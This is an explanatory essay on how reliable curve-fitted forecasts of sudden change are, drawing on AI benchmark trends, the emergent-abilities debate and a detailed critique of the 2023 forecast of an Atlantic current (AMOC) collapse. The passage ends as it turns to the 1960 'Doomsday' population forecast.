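# How much to trust trend-fitted forecasts of sudden change in AI progress

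## What a fitted curve can and cannot say about sudden change

A trend-fitted forecast is made by fitting a simple curve to past measurements and extending it beyond the last one. Demographers, epidemiologists, oil analysts and researchers who study the pace of artificial intelligence all make such forecasts. Most of the AI forecasts use either models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, or the computing power used to train the models. Some predict steady progress, while others predict a sudden change, such as a year in which the pace of progress doubles or a date at which the curve runs off the top of the chart.

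*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a forecast of steady progress. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. The best models had gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers extended that line by three years to forecast a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. They called the extrapolation naive because slower growth in computing power could flatten the line and AI systems that help with AI research could steepen it. How much to trust the forecast depends on whether the scale measures what people mean by capability, whether a straight line is the right curve, and how wide the uncertainty range should be. These problems are more severe for forecasts of sudden change.

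### Four kinds of sudden change

People use "discontinuity" for at least four different things, and good evidence for one of them can be poor evidence for another.

In a *jump in level*, the points on a chart leap from one line to a higher one, then continue at the old slope. AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures a jump in years of progress on the earlier trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a technology that had been gaining two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, when a new invention takes it to 800. That is a hundred years of progress in five, so the invention came 95 years early. The size of the jump depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier progress. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian ship of the nineteenth century, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in Royal Navy warships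 if that trend was exponential, but 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size, if it was hyperbolic.

A *break in slope* leaves no gap. The points rise at one rate up to some date, the trend break, and at another rate after it. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, used an equation from public health research that keeps a jump and a break apart:

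y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − τ)D + error

Here t is time, τ is the date of the change, and D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. β₂ is the size of the jump and β₃ is the change of slope. Turner and colleagues fitted the equation to 190 published series with six standard methods. Depending on the pair, two methods disagreed about whether a change was statistically significant in 4% to 25% of comparisons, even though the date of the change was known beforehand. A forecaster who also has to search for the date has more chances to make a mistake. Ho and colleagues searched for an acceleration in artificial capability data they had generated without one, and got a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

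In *growth that diverges at a finite date*, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the curve steepens without a step or a corner. This growth is called superexponential. Some superexponential curves reach infinity at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity. No population or economy can become infinite, so Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, treat the date as a sign that the growth must give way to some other behaviour around then.

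That other behaviour would be a *shift to a different regime*, a change in the process that generates the data. On a chart, the series follows one pattern and then settles into another, where it may stay even after the original conditions return. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes three ways a climate system can make this shift. A slow change in conditions can make its present state unstable, a random disturbance can knock it out of a state that was still stable, or conditions can change too fast for it to keep up. A smooth curve fitted to the old regime may contain no sign of the second or third. Thresholds are also hard to find after the fact. The review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large meta-analysis of field data in which threshold-type responses to small changes were rarely detectable.

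The same data can also fit more than one kind of curve. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a trend that is almost flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards. An analyst may call it exponential growth since 1900, with no break, or a straight line since 1967, with a large break. The choice of axis can similarly affect whether a change looks sudden. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor, but it seems to bend sharply on an ordinary axis.

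### Four curves, and what each settles in advance

A forecaster first picks a functional form, meaning a family of curves. Software then adjusts the parameters to find the curve in that family that passes closest to the points. In the formulas below, the parameters are all the letters except y, t and the constant e (about 2.718).

| Form | Formula | How it grows | Built into the form |
|---|---|---|---|
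| Straight line | y = a + bt | by the same amount each year | no ceiling, no date of infinity |
| Exponential | y = A·e^(kt) | by the same percentage each year | a constant doubling time |
| Logistic | y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | almost exponentially at first, then ever more slowly | a ceiling at L |
| Hyperbola | y = C/(T − t)^q | by a percentage that keeps rising | infinity at date T |

In the logistic, the term with e shrinks towards zero as time passes, so y approaches L and never exceeds it. At the midpoint t₀, y reaches half of L and growth begins to slow. In the hyperbola, the denominator shrinks to zero as t approaches T. With C = 100, T = 10 and q = 1, the value is 10 in year 0, 20 in year 5, 40 in year 7.5 and 80 in year 8.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many occur before year 10.

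Fitting a logistic curve to a rising series always produces a ceiling, possibly an absurdly high one, and fitting a hyperbola always produces a date at which the curve reaches infinity, whether or not the real trend has either. These features come from the formulas, and the data only determine where the ceiling or date falls.

Small errors in the data may move the predicted date a long way. A hyperbola follows from assuming that the growth rate rises in proportion to y^δ, where y is the current level. Johansen and Sornette point out that any positive δ, however small, produces a singularity. The exponent q in the table equals 1/δ, and the time left until the curve reaches infinity is 1 divided by δ times the current growth rate. For something that now grows at 10% a year, that time is 10 years if δ = 1, 100 years if δ = 0.1, and 1,000 years if δ = 0.01. At δ = 0 the curve is an ordinary exponential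 and never reaches infinity. Yet over a ten-year record, δ = 0.1 raises the growth rate only from 10% to about 11%, a change that a little noise would hide. Johansen and Sornette had this problem with their own historical series. When they let the computer choose the date freely, many different solutions fitted almost equally well.

### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

Choosing between an exponential and a logistic curve is difficult for the same reason. For example, suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first double every year. One grows exponentially, and the other two follow logistic curves with ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000.

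| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

In year 6 the lowest and highest values are 6% apart, but an analyst would see an even smaller difference, because an exponential that grows 98% a year instead of 100% matches the lower logistic in years 0 and 6 and stays within 3% of it in between. By year 14, that exponential is about 15 times as high as the logistic.

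The reason is that the growth rate in the logistic equation is k(1 − y/L), which is very close to k while y is small compared with L. Early data therefore carry plenty of information about k and almost none about L, as *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains. The paper also constructs S-shaped curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Below that point, even infinitely many noise-free measurements would not distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5.

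When analysts fit a logistic curve, they tend to err by placing the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper on COVID-19 that predicted a peak in late October and a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times that. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, conclude that nobody can calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it happens.

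A logistic fit at least shows its user when the ceiling is uncertain. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide range for the ceiling when the data stop partway up the curve. An exponential fit to the same points doesn't show this uncertainty, because it is formally a logistic whose ceiling is fixed at infinity. Sandberg and colleagues call the resulting appearance of precision "spurious certainty".

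The trouble is smaller when the ceiling is known in advance. No benchmark score can exceed 100%, so an S-curve is a natural choice for a single benchmark, and Ho and colleagues use one for each of theirs. The capability underlying the scores has no known limit, and it is disputed which curve suits it.

### Jumps that come from the scale

Sometimes the scoring method produces the jump. Suppose an AI model must get all 50 steps of a task right, and each step succeeds independently with probability 0.90. The model then has a 0.5% chance (0.90⁵⁰) of completing the task. At 0.95 per step the chance is 8%, and at 0.99 it is 61%. If we chart the same improvement in three ways, success per step climbs modestly, whole-task success stays near zero and then rises steeply, and the average number of mistakes falls gently from 5 to 2.5 to 0.5.

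This arithmetic was central to a dispute in 2022 and 2023 over "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the term for abilities that smaller language models lack and larger ones have, and that therefore could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems across several orders of magnitude of training computation, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the suggested design change, simply by being larger, so a forecast that extended the flat line would have been wrong.

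Wei and colleagues recognized that scoring might partly explain the jumps. An all-or-nothing score can hide gradual gains, and they found that a continuous measure, based on the probability a model gives to the right answer, was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require getting every part of a long answer right. The continuous measure also did not let them predict the model size at which a jump would occur.

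Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), went much further and argued that scoring was the main cause. Their model generalizes the 50-step calculation. If a model gets each token (a word fragment or digit) right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability of about p^L. They tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a smooth rise. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Small tests can miss such low success rates, since a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all 100 tasks in a test. They also reviewed the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, and found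 that over 92% appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They then produced new "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the mirage explanation, which attributes sudden jumps to the choice of score, accounts for some of the reported cases but not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by their size. On certain tasks, performance rose sharply only once the loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several continuous measures that shift abruptly at the same moment. *Why are LLMs' abilities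 emergent?* (2025) describes a different objection to claims of emergence, that many of the abilities are not new but combine memory, knowledge of language and the ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

A jump in a score is weak evidence that the underlying ability jumped too. The all-or-nothing score is still valid, because a customer who needs all 50 steps cares about the move from 0.5% to 61%, and for that customer the change is sudden. But a forecaster who had the success rate per step might have predicted it.

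### Where the error comes from

The capability line of Ho and colleagues can serve to separate four sources of error.

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's structure, which includes both the choice of curve and the assumption that the curve will keep applying. Extending the capability line in September 2024 would have given a forecast slightly too low for the following year, probably because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

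Even when a curve has the right form, errors in estimating its parameters can make the forecast wrong. The 95% range for the slope was 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, so the gain over three years could range from about 1.35 to 2.0 units.

The proxy is the measured series that stands for something nobody can measure directly. One number cannot capture every skill. For example, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores implied, and worse on a benchmark that involves images.

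The data are also a source of error. Points scatter around any curve, some benchmarks contain faulty questions that keep scores below 100%, and testers run the same benchmark in different ways.

More data points reduce the error in the parameters. They do much less to reduce the errors from a wrong curve or a poor proxy, which are the ones that grow as the forecast reaches further ahead. Ben-Yami and Boers (2024), who examined predictions of the collapse of an Atlantic current, argue that uncertainties of this sort will affect any such extrapolation.

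### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Forecasters usually report a range around their central number, which may be a confidence interval or a prediction interval. A confidence interval gives a range for a parameter, such as a slope, or for the height of the trend line at some date. If the model is right, 95% confidence intervals calculated from repeated samples would contain the true value 95% of the time. A prediction interval gives a range for a future observation. It has to be wider than the confidence interval for the line at the same date, because observations don't fall exactly on the line.

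When a straight line is fitted to n points, the 95% confidence interval for the height of the line extends c·s·√h to either side, and the 95% prediction interval for a new point extends c·s·√(1 + h). Here s is the typical scatter of the points around the line, c is a constant that depends on n, and h is 1/n plus a term that grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data. With ten yearly scores that scatter by about 4 points, c is 2.31. In the middle of the record, the confidence interval is ±2.9 points and the prediction interval is ±9.7. Five years after the last score, they are ±10.1 and ±13.7. A reader who mistakes the confidence interval for the prediction interval will expect too much accuracy, especially near the data.

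Both formulas assume that the line is the right curve. The table of exponentials and logistics shows how much a forecast depends on that assumption. Suppose the true curve is the logistic with a ceiling of 1,000, measured once a year from year 0 to year 6 with random errors of about 5%. An exponential fits those seven points very well, but it forecasts about 14,600 for year 14, with a 95% prediction interval of roughly 10,800 to 19,700, while the true value is 943.

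Standard prediction intervals for time series typically count only random scatter and omit uncertainty in the parameters, according to *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), a post on the statistics blog freerangestats.info. Careful forecasters state the assumptions behind their ranges. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gave a 95% range of 2037 to 2109 for the collapse, assuming that its model was approximately correct.

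Coverage is how often a procedure's intervals contain the true value. It can only be measured against outcomes, and AI forecasting has few so far. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND that language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, found that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check its methods. The nearest substitute is an out-of-sample test, in which the forecaster fits the curve only to the earlier part of the record and counts how many of the later points fall inside the intervals.

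## The predicted collapse of an Atlantic current

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface of the Atlantic and colder, fresher water back south at depth. It moves so much heat into the Northern Hemisphere that its collapse would cool the land around the North Atlantic and disrupt monsoons as far away as India. In theory, such a circulation can switch between "on" and "off" states, but it is unclear whether the real AMOC can, according to the overview *Atlantic overturning*.

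In July 2023 Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen of the University of Copenhagen published *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, which predicted that the current would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% confidence interval of 2025 to 2095. After correcting a coding error, they moved the interval to 2037–2109. They were forecasting a shift to a different regime using a record that contains no such shift. Critics have since tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer, and their objections cover all four sources of error: the structure of the model, its parameters, the proxy and the data.

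### Turning sea temperatures into a date

Instruments have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004. For a longer record, the Ditlevsens used the surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, a region of rotating currents in the northern North Atlantic, because a weaker AMOC brings less heat there. They took monthly temperatures for 1870 to 2020 from the HadISST dataset and removed the seasonal cycle by subtracting each calendar month's long-run average. Global warming also heats the region regardless of the current, so they subtracted twice the rise in the global mean sea temperature, reasoning that the far north warms faster than the world as a whole. Climate scientists call the resulting proxy a fingerprint of the AMOC.

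They then looked for early-warning signals. A system that is losing stability recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its fluctuations grow (higher variance) and each month's value resembles the last more closely (higher autocorrelation). The Ditlevsens calculated both measures in a moving 50-year window. Both rose above their normal range around 1970 and stayed there, so the Ditlevsens concluded that the AMOC was moving towards a tipping point.

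To find out when it would get there, they needed an equation:

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ)dt + σdB

X is the fingerprint, and dX is its change over a short time dt. The term σdB adds random disturbances. λ is the outside pressure on the current, and it starts out negative. While λ is negative, the predictable part of the change is zero at two values of X. One is m + √(|λ|/A), to which X returns after a small disturbance. The other is m − √(|λ|/A), and if X drops below it, X keeps falling. As λ rises towards zero, the two values move closer together, and at zero they merge and disappear. X then has no value to settle at, so it keeps falling and the current collapses. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation.

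The Ditlevsens assumed that λ was constant until 1924 and has risen linearly since. The tipping date is the year λ reaches zero. The variance of X is proportional to 1/√|λ|, so it doubles by the time λ is three quarters of the way to zero, which would be around 2030 if the collapse comes in 2065.

They estimated the date in two ways. In the simpler one, they converted the variance in each window into a value of λ, fitted a straight line to those values and extended it to zero, which gave 2057. The other was maximum likelihood, in which a computer searches for the parameter values that make the observed monthly record most probable. This now gives 2065.

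The interval came from a parametric bootstrap. The Ditlevsens used the fitted equation to simulate 1,000 artificial records, estimated a tipping date from each, and took the range that held the middle 95% of those dates. This range indicates how far random noise could have pushed the estimate if the fitted values are close to the true ones, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

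The interval has moved several times, although the temperature record behind it has not changed. The April 2023 preprint gave 2034–2128. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that it became 2021–2079 during peer review, which put the start two years before the paper came out. The published version gave 2025–2095. Anders Gantzhorn Kristensen then found that one step of the likelihood calculation partly used the previous month's observation where it needed the current one. The Ditlevsens posted corrected code in September 2024 as *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, and the journal printed the correction a year later. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025) reported in *Author Correction* that fixing the error moved the central estimate by eight years.

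### A tipping point built into the equation

The Ditlevsens' equation has a tipping point whatever its parameter values, just as a hyperbola always reaches infinity at some date. Fitting the equation to data can therefore show when a tipping point would come, but it can't test whether there is one.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tried the method on a system that cannot tip. They simulated 10,000 records from a linear model, in which the pull back to equilibrium never weakens, but added a slow downward drift and made the random disturbances more persistent over time. The maximum-likelihood method wrongly gave a finite tipping date every time. A cruder method, which extends the trend in autocorrelation, correctly gave no date in about a quarter of cases. A third method, which allows for persistent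 disturbances, did so in about half, as one would expect when the true trend is flat and the fitted trend is equally likely to slope towards the threshold or away from it.

One could object that this linear model has little to do with the Atlantic. Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, built their test from the Ditlevsens' own fingerprint. They replaced the squared term in the equation with a cubic one:

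dX = −(A(X − m)³ + C(X − m) + λ)dt + σdB

This equation can describe a system with or without a tipping point. When A is positive, the sign of C determines which. If C is negative, X can have two stable values for the same λ, and it jumps from one to the other when λ passes a threshold. If C is positive, X has exactly one stable value for each λ and changes smoothly as λ changes. The best fit to the fingerprint had C = 1.68, so the fitted model has no tipping point, and the AMOC continues to weaken in it without a sudden collapse.

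The cubic also fitted the record at least as well as the original equation. Morr and colleagues compared the two on AIC and BIC, standard scores that improve with a closer fit and worsen with extra parameters, and the cubic scored better by 10 points on one and 5 on the other. The cubic may not be the true model of the AMOC, but the record gives no reason to prefer the equation that includes a collapse.

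Next they simulated 1,000 records from the fitted cubic and applied the Ditlevsens' method to them. About 75% passed the Ditlevsens' test for early-warning signals, the same share as among records simulated from the Ditlevsens' own equation. None of the records from the cubic had a collapse ahead, yet the method gave tipping dates that clustered around the middle of this century. The method therefore tends to produce a mid-century date whether or not the AMOC is about to tip, so getting one from the real record is weak evidence that it will.

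Checking the fit would not have exposed the problem. The Ditlevsens had supported their equation with a quantile-quantile plot, which compares the errors left over after fitting with the errors the model predicts. The artificial records from the cubic also passed that check.

The Ditlevsens' physical argument for their equation was that every system of this type behaves as the equation describes when it is close to a fold. They also pointed to an older comparison of climate models, in which the strength of the current followed the equation's square-root curve surprisingly well even far from the threshold. But the mathematical guarantee holds only very near the threshold, and nobody knows how near the AMOC is. Ben-Yami and colleagues ran the method on the Stommel-Cessi model, a simple two-variable model of the circulation that does have a fold, and the estimated collapse dates were too early.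 The fluctuations also differ in timing. In the fitted equation, disturbances fade within about four months, while the AMOC in large climate models varies most over periods of 5 to 100 years. The method can mistake one of these slow natural swings for a trend towards collapse.

A test on a detailed climate model that is known to tip would be more convincing. A peer reviewer suggested something similar, and the Ditlevsens replied that the idea was worth pursuing but suitable simulations were hard to find. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra soon produced one in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (2024). They added fresh water to the North Atlantic in the Community Earth System Model until the circulation collapsed, the first such event in that model, and found that the usual statistical warning signals depended on which stretch of the simulation they analysed.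 Ben-Yami and colleagues report that the Ditlevsens' method had the same weakness, and that most 150-year stretches, about as long as the Ditlevsens' 151-year record, did not yield an accurate date.

The forecast also assumes that λ changes linearly. The Ditlevsens chose a straight line as the simplest option for a driver they could not identify. They noted that the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, which determines its warming effect, has risen almost linearly in the industrial era. Ben-Yami and colleagues reply that it would keep rising this way only in an extreme scenario with no climate policy and rapid growth in fossil fuel use. The driver may not have changed linearly in the past either, because air pollution probably held back the weakening of the AMOC in recent decades.

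The pace of future emissions could strongly affect when the AMOC collapses, if it does. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, raised carbon dioxide in a climate model by only 0.5 parts per million a year, and the AMOC did not collapse even at 5.5 °C of global warming. With faster increases, it collapsed at about 2 °C. If the real ocean behaves like this, the date of a collapse depends on decisions about emissions that nobody has made yet, and those can't be inferred from past temperatures.

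### Why the interval was too narrow

If the Ditlevsens' equation is right, their 95% intervals should contain the true tipping date at least 95% of the time, whatever the true parameters are. Morr and colleagues checked this by simulation. They picked values for A and the tipping date, generated 1,000 records from the equation, ran the whole interval procedure on each, and counted how many intervals contained the date.

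With A = 0.05 and a collapse in the year 3924, almost none of the intervals contained the true date. The original code could not handle values of A much below 0.1, so Morr and colleagues wrote a version that could, and coverage rose to 45%. The procedure also failed with less extreme values, A = 0.4 and a collapse in 2174. In about 15% of those simulations, the interval was at least as early as the published one, beginning no later than 2037 and ending no later than 2109. A valid 95% procedure would miss the true date, in either direction, at most 5% of the time.

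The bias shrank when Morr and colleagues set the true values to the Ditlevsens' estimates, A = 0.86 and 2065. The problem could therefore escape notice in a bootstrap, which simulates records only from the estimated values and so can't show that the procedure fails for other values that might be the true ones.

Morr and colleagues trace much of the failure to a penalty that the Ditlevsens had added to the likelihood calculation. When the equation is fitted to simulated records, low values of A tend to go with late tipping dates. The supplement to the preprint explains that the calculation divides by A, which makes the estimates sensitive when A is small. To steady them, the Ditlevsens made values of A below 1 count as less likely, by taking this amount off the logarithm of the likelihood:

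penalty = 0.004 × n × (1/A − 1)

Here n is the number of monthly observations after 1924, about 1,160. At the Ditlevsens' estimate of A = 0.86, the penalty is under 1. At A = 0.5 it is about 4.6, which is equivalent to judging that value a hundred times less probable before looking at the data. At A = 0.1 it is about 42, which effectively rules the value out. By discouraging low values of A, the penalty also removed most of the late dates.

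The bias first made the original estimate too early. The Ditlevsens then simulated 1,000 bootstrap records from that estimate, and the bias made the estimate from each simulated record earlier still. The resulting interval was too early and too narrow.

Statisticians often use penalties to stabilize an estimate, accepting some bias in return. The Ditlevsens chose the weight of 0.004 because it gave the smallest average error on simulated records. Morr and colleagues got the same weight when they followed this method, which the Ditlevsens had explained to them privately. But they object that the weight strongly affects the upper end of the interval, and that the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the weight.

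Morr and colleagues recalculated the range with other treatments of A. Some of their calculations were Bayesian: they started with a prior (a distribution describing how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the data) and updated it with the record.

| Treatment of A | Method | 95% range for the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalty | Bootstrap | 2037–2109 |
| No penalty, original code | Bootstrap | 2042–2834 |
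| No penalty, improved code | Bootstrap | 2042–5108 |
| Original penalty used as the prior | Bayesian | 2039–2109 |
| All values from 0.1 to 10 equally plausible | Bayesian | 2050–2350 |
| Very small and very large values mildly discouraged | Bayesian | 2055–2512 |

All six rows use the same fingerprint and the same basic equation, yet the start of the range moves by less than 20 years and the end by up to 3,000. If the equation is right, the record contains some information about how soon the AMOC could tip but very little about how late. Similarly, the early part of a logistic curve contains little information about its ceiling.

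Without the penalty, coverage in the simulations came much closer to 95%, so Morr and colleagues regard the wider bootstrap ranges as a better measure of the sampling error. They consider the last row the most reliable of the Bayesian results. Its median is 2122, later than the end of the published interval. Even this calculation assumes that the AMOC will tip within the next 10,000 years or so, because the equation requires a tipping point.

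They also object to the Ditlevsens' statement that a transition is "most likely to occur around 2037–2109". A 95% confidence interval doesn't support that wording, because the 95% is not the probability that this particular range contains the true date. A Bayesian range does give such a probability, but only if you accept both the prior and the equation.

### The proxy and the temperature records

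The choice to subtract twice the global mean temperature turned out to matter as well. Earlier researchers had subtracted it once. A reviewer asked the Ditlevsens to try one, two and three times, and the corrected paper gives these results:

| Global mean subtracted | Estimated collapse | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Twice | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

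With the standard fingerprint, the best estimate falls outside the interval the Ditlevsens reported as their main result. They acknowledged a delay of 58 years but said their overall conclusion did not change. In the table they had sent to the reviewers, before the coding error was discovered, the delay was 25 years.

The Ditlevsens defended the factor of two by comparing the fingerprint with estimates of the current's strength from five ship surveys between 1957 and 2004. The best match came from subtracting 1.95 times the global mean. Morr and colleagues could not reproduce this. From the same surveys they got a best value of 0.29, or 0.92 if they shifted the survey data to resemble the Ditlevsens' chart. They also looked at the Pacific at similar latitudes, where the sea has warmed about 1.02 times as fast as the global average. None of this proves that subtracting the mean once is correct,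 and they don't claim that it does. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper warning of a collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), a collection of scientists' comments for journalists, Penny Holliday of Britain's National Oceanography Centre had already criticized the use of the surveys, saying that five snapshots taken years apart give a highly misleading impression of decline.

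Morr and colleagues found two mistakes in the fingerprint. When averaging over the region, the Ditlevsens weighted each temperature by the area of its grid cell but did not divide by the sum of the weights. They also included cells covered by sea ice, at a fixed −1.8 °C, although the temperature under ice does not measure the heat a current delivers. Correcting these mistakes hardly changed the tipping date. But the rise in variance and autocorrelation was no longer statistically significant by the Ditlevsens' own test, and the Ditlevsens had estimated a date only after establishing that rise.

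Even a perfectly calculated fingerprint would be an uncertain guide to the AMOC. Winds and air pollution also affect temperatures in the subpolar gyre, and the correlation between the fingerprint and the current's strength varies with the period studied. The gyre may even have its own tipping point, which could be the source of the warning signals. Researchers have proposed other fingerprints, such as the dipole index, which is the temperature difference between the North and South Atlantic. When Morr and colleagues applied the Ditlevsens' method to this index, the predicted collapse dates ranged from centuries to millennia away.

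Researchers still disagree about what the fingerprints show. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) reach opposing conclusions.

This method relies on changes in variance, which the temperature data distort. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, so the HadISST dataset fills large gaps with estimates. Its technique pulls the estimates towards the average wherever data are scarce, which makes early temperatures look less variable than they were. As measurements became more plentiful, the recorded variance grew, even where the ocean had not changed. In the Ditlevsens' simpler method, the remaining distance to the tipping point is inversely proportional to the square of the variance, so an artificial 10%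 rise in variance cuts the apparent distance by about 17%.

Datasets differ in how they fill the gaps. Ben-Yami and colleagues calculated the Ditlevsens' fingerprint from three of them, and the maximum-likelihood dates for the collapse ranged from the 2000s with HadISST to the 3000s with ERSSTv5. When they included other fingerprints, the latest date was after 4700. The third dataset, HadCRUT5, comes in 200 versions that represent the uncertainty in the old measurements. The dates from these versions spread over several thousand years, and for some fingerprints almost a quarter of the versions gave a date infinitely far in the future.

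Those calculations used the method before its code was corrected. Morr and colleagues repeated them with the corrected code and a suitable penalty for each series, and the dates still spread over thousands of years. Better statistics cannot remove this part of the uncertainty, because nobody can now take the missing measurements.

### The warning and the date

The Ditlevsens acknowledged that their result depended on the model. They wrote that other mechanisms might be at work, in which case the uncertainty would be larger, and that the collapse might be only partial. They defended publishing on the grounds that they had made as few assumptions as they could and that, with so much at stake, it would be wrong to ignore clear signs of danger. They do not appear to have published a reply to Morr and colleagues.

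Some of these caveats came out of peer review. In the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer thought the paper important but objected to "around 2057" in the abstract, because it suggested a precision the analysis didn't have and invited misleading headlines. The Ditlevsens changed it to "around mid-century". Another reviewer found no flaw in the analysis but said the manuscript overstated its reliability and lacked reflection on its assumptions. The Ditlevsens answered that one can calculate confidence within a model but not the model's reliability, and called this the Achilles' heel of all confidence intervals. The published paper still predicts tipping "with high confidence".

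One reviewer suggested that the variance might be rising because the disturbances from the climate were changing. The Ditlevsens thought this unlikely, since it would take a strange coincidence for such changes to produce the warning signals. Ben-Yami and colleagues later got false tipping dates from changes of this kind in their linear model. Two of the three reviewers had mentioned that they were not statisticians, and none asked about the penalty. All three ended up supporting publication.

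Several climate scientists took the warning seriously without endorsing the date. Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research said, in a statement published by Science Media Centre España, that the location of the tipping point was still very uncertain, but that the paper added to evidence that it is much closer than scientists had believed a few years earlier. Rahmstorf said one would want to rule out such a risk with 99.9% certainty. Tim Lenton of the University of Exeter told the Science Media Centre that the paper made important improvements to early-warning methods. Jochem Marotzke of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology was much more critical. Marotzke considered the mathematics solid but the starting equation highly dubious, and saw no reason to revise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would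 occur before 2100.

Climate models give some support to both positions. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* (2026), researchers have now shown in models of every level of complexity that enough fresh water can make the AMOC weaken abruptly and irreversibly. That answers part of Marotzke's objection that the more comprehensive models did not show such a tipping point. But none of the latest-generation models the IPCC assessed simulated an abrupt collapse this century. The IPCC has less confidence in this finding than it used to, partly because many scientists suspect that the models make the AMOC too stable.

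The critics still see a risk of collapse. Morr and colleagues write that the AMOC might collapse abruptly or irreversibly and may already have lost stability, and they call for immediate action on climate change. Niklas Boers, who co-wrote both critiques, said in 2023 that the data support a loss of stability over the past century, but he rejected the attempt to predict the year or even the decade of a collapse.

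This position is consistent, because detecting a loss of stability requires fewer assumptions than dating a collapse. To detect the loss, an analyst only has to show that the AMOC now recovers from disturbances more slowly than it did. To give a date, the analyst must also assume that a threshold exists, that a particular equation describes the approach to it, and that the pressure on the current will keep rising as before. Ben-Yami and colleagues report that when each calculation includes the uncertainty in the temperature data, the loss of stability remains statistically significant across several fingerprints, but the range for the date runs from 2050 to infinity.

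## The 1960 forecast of infinite population on 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a forecast that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In *Doomsday*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960) based this forecast on a hyperbola fitted to 24 estimates of world population spanning about two thousand years. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Their forecast date has now passed, unlike the one for the collapse of the Atlantic current, so we can compare the forecast with what happened.

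### Why they expected growth to speed up

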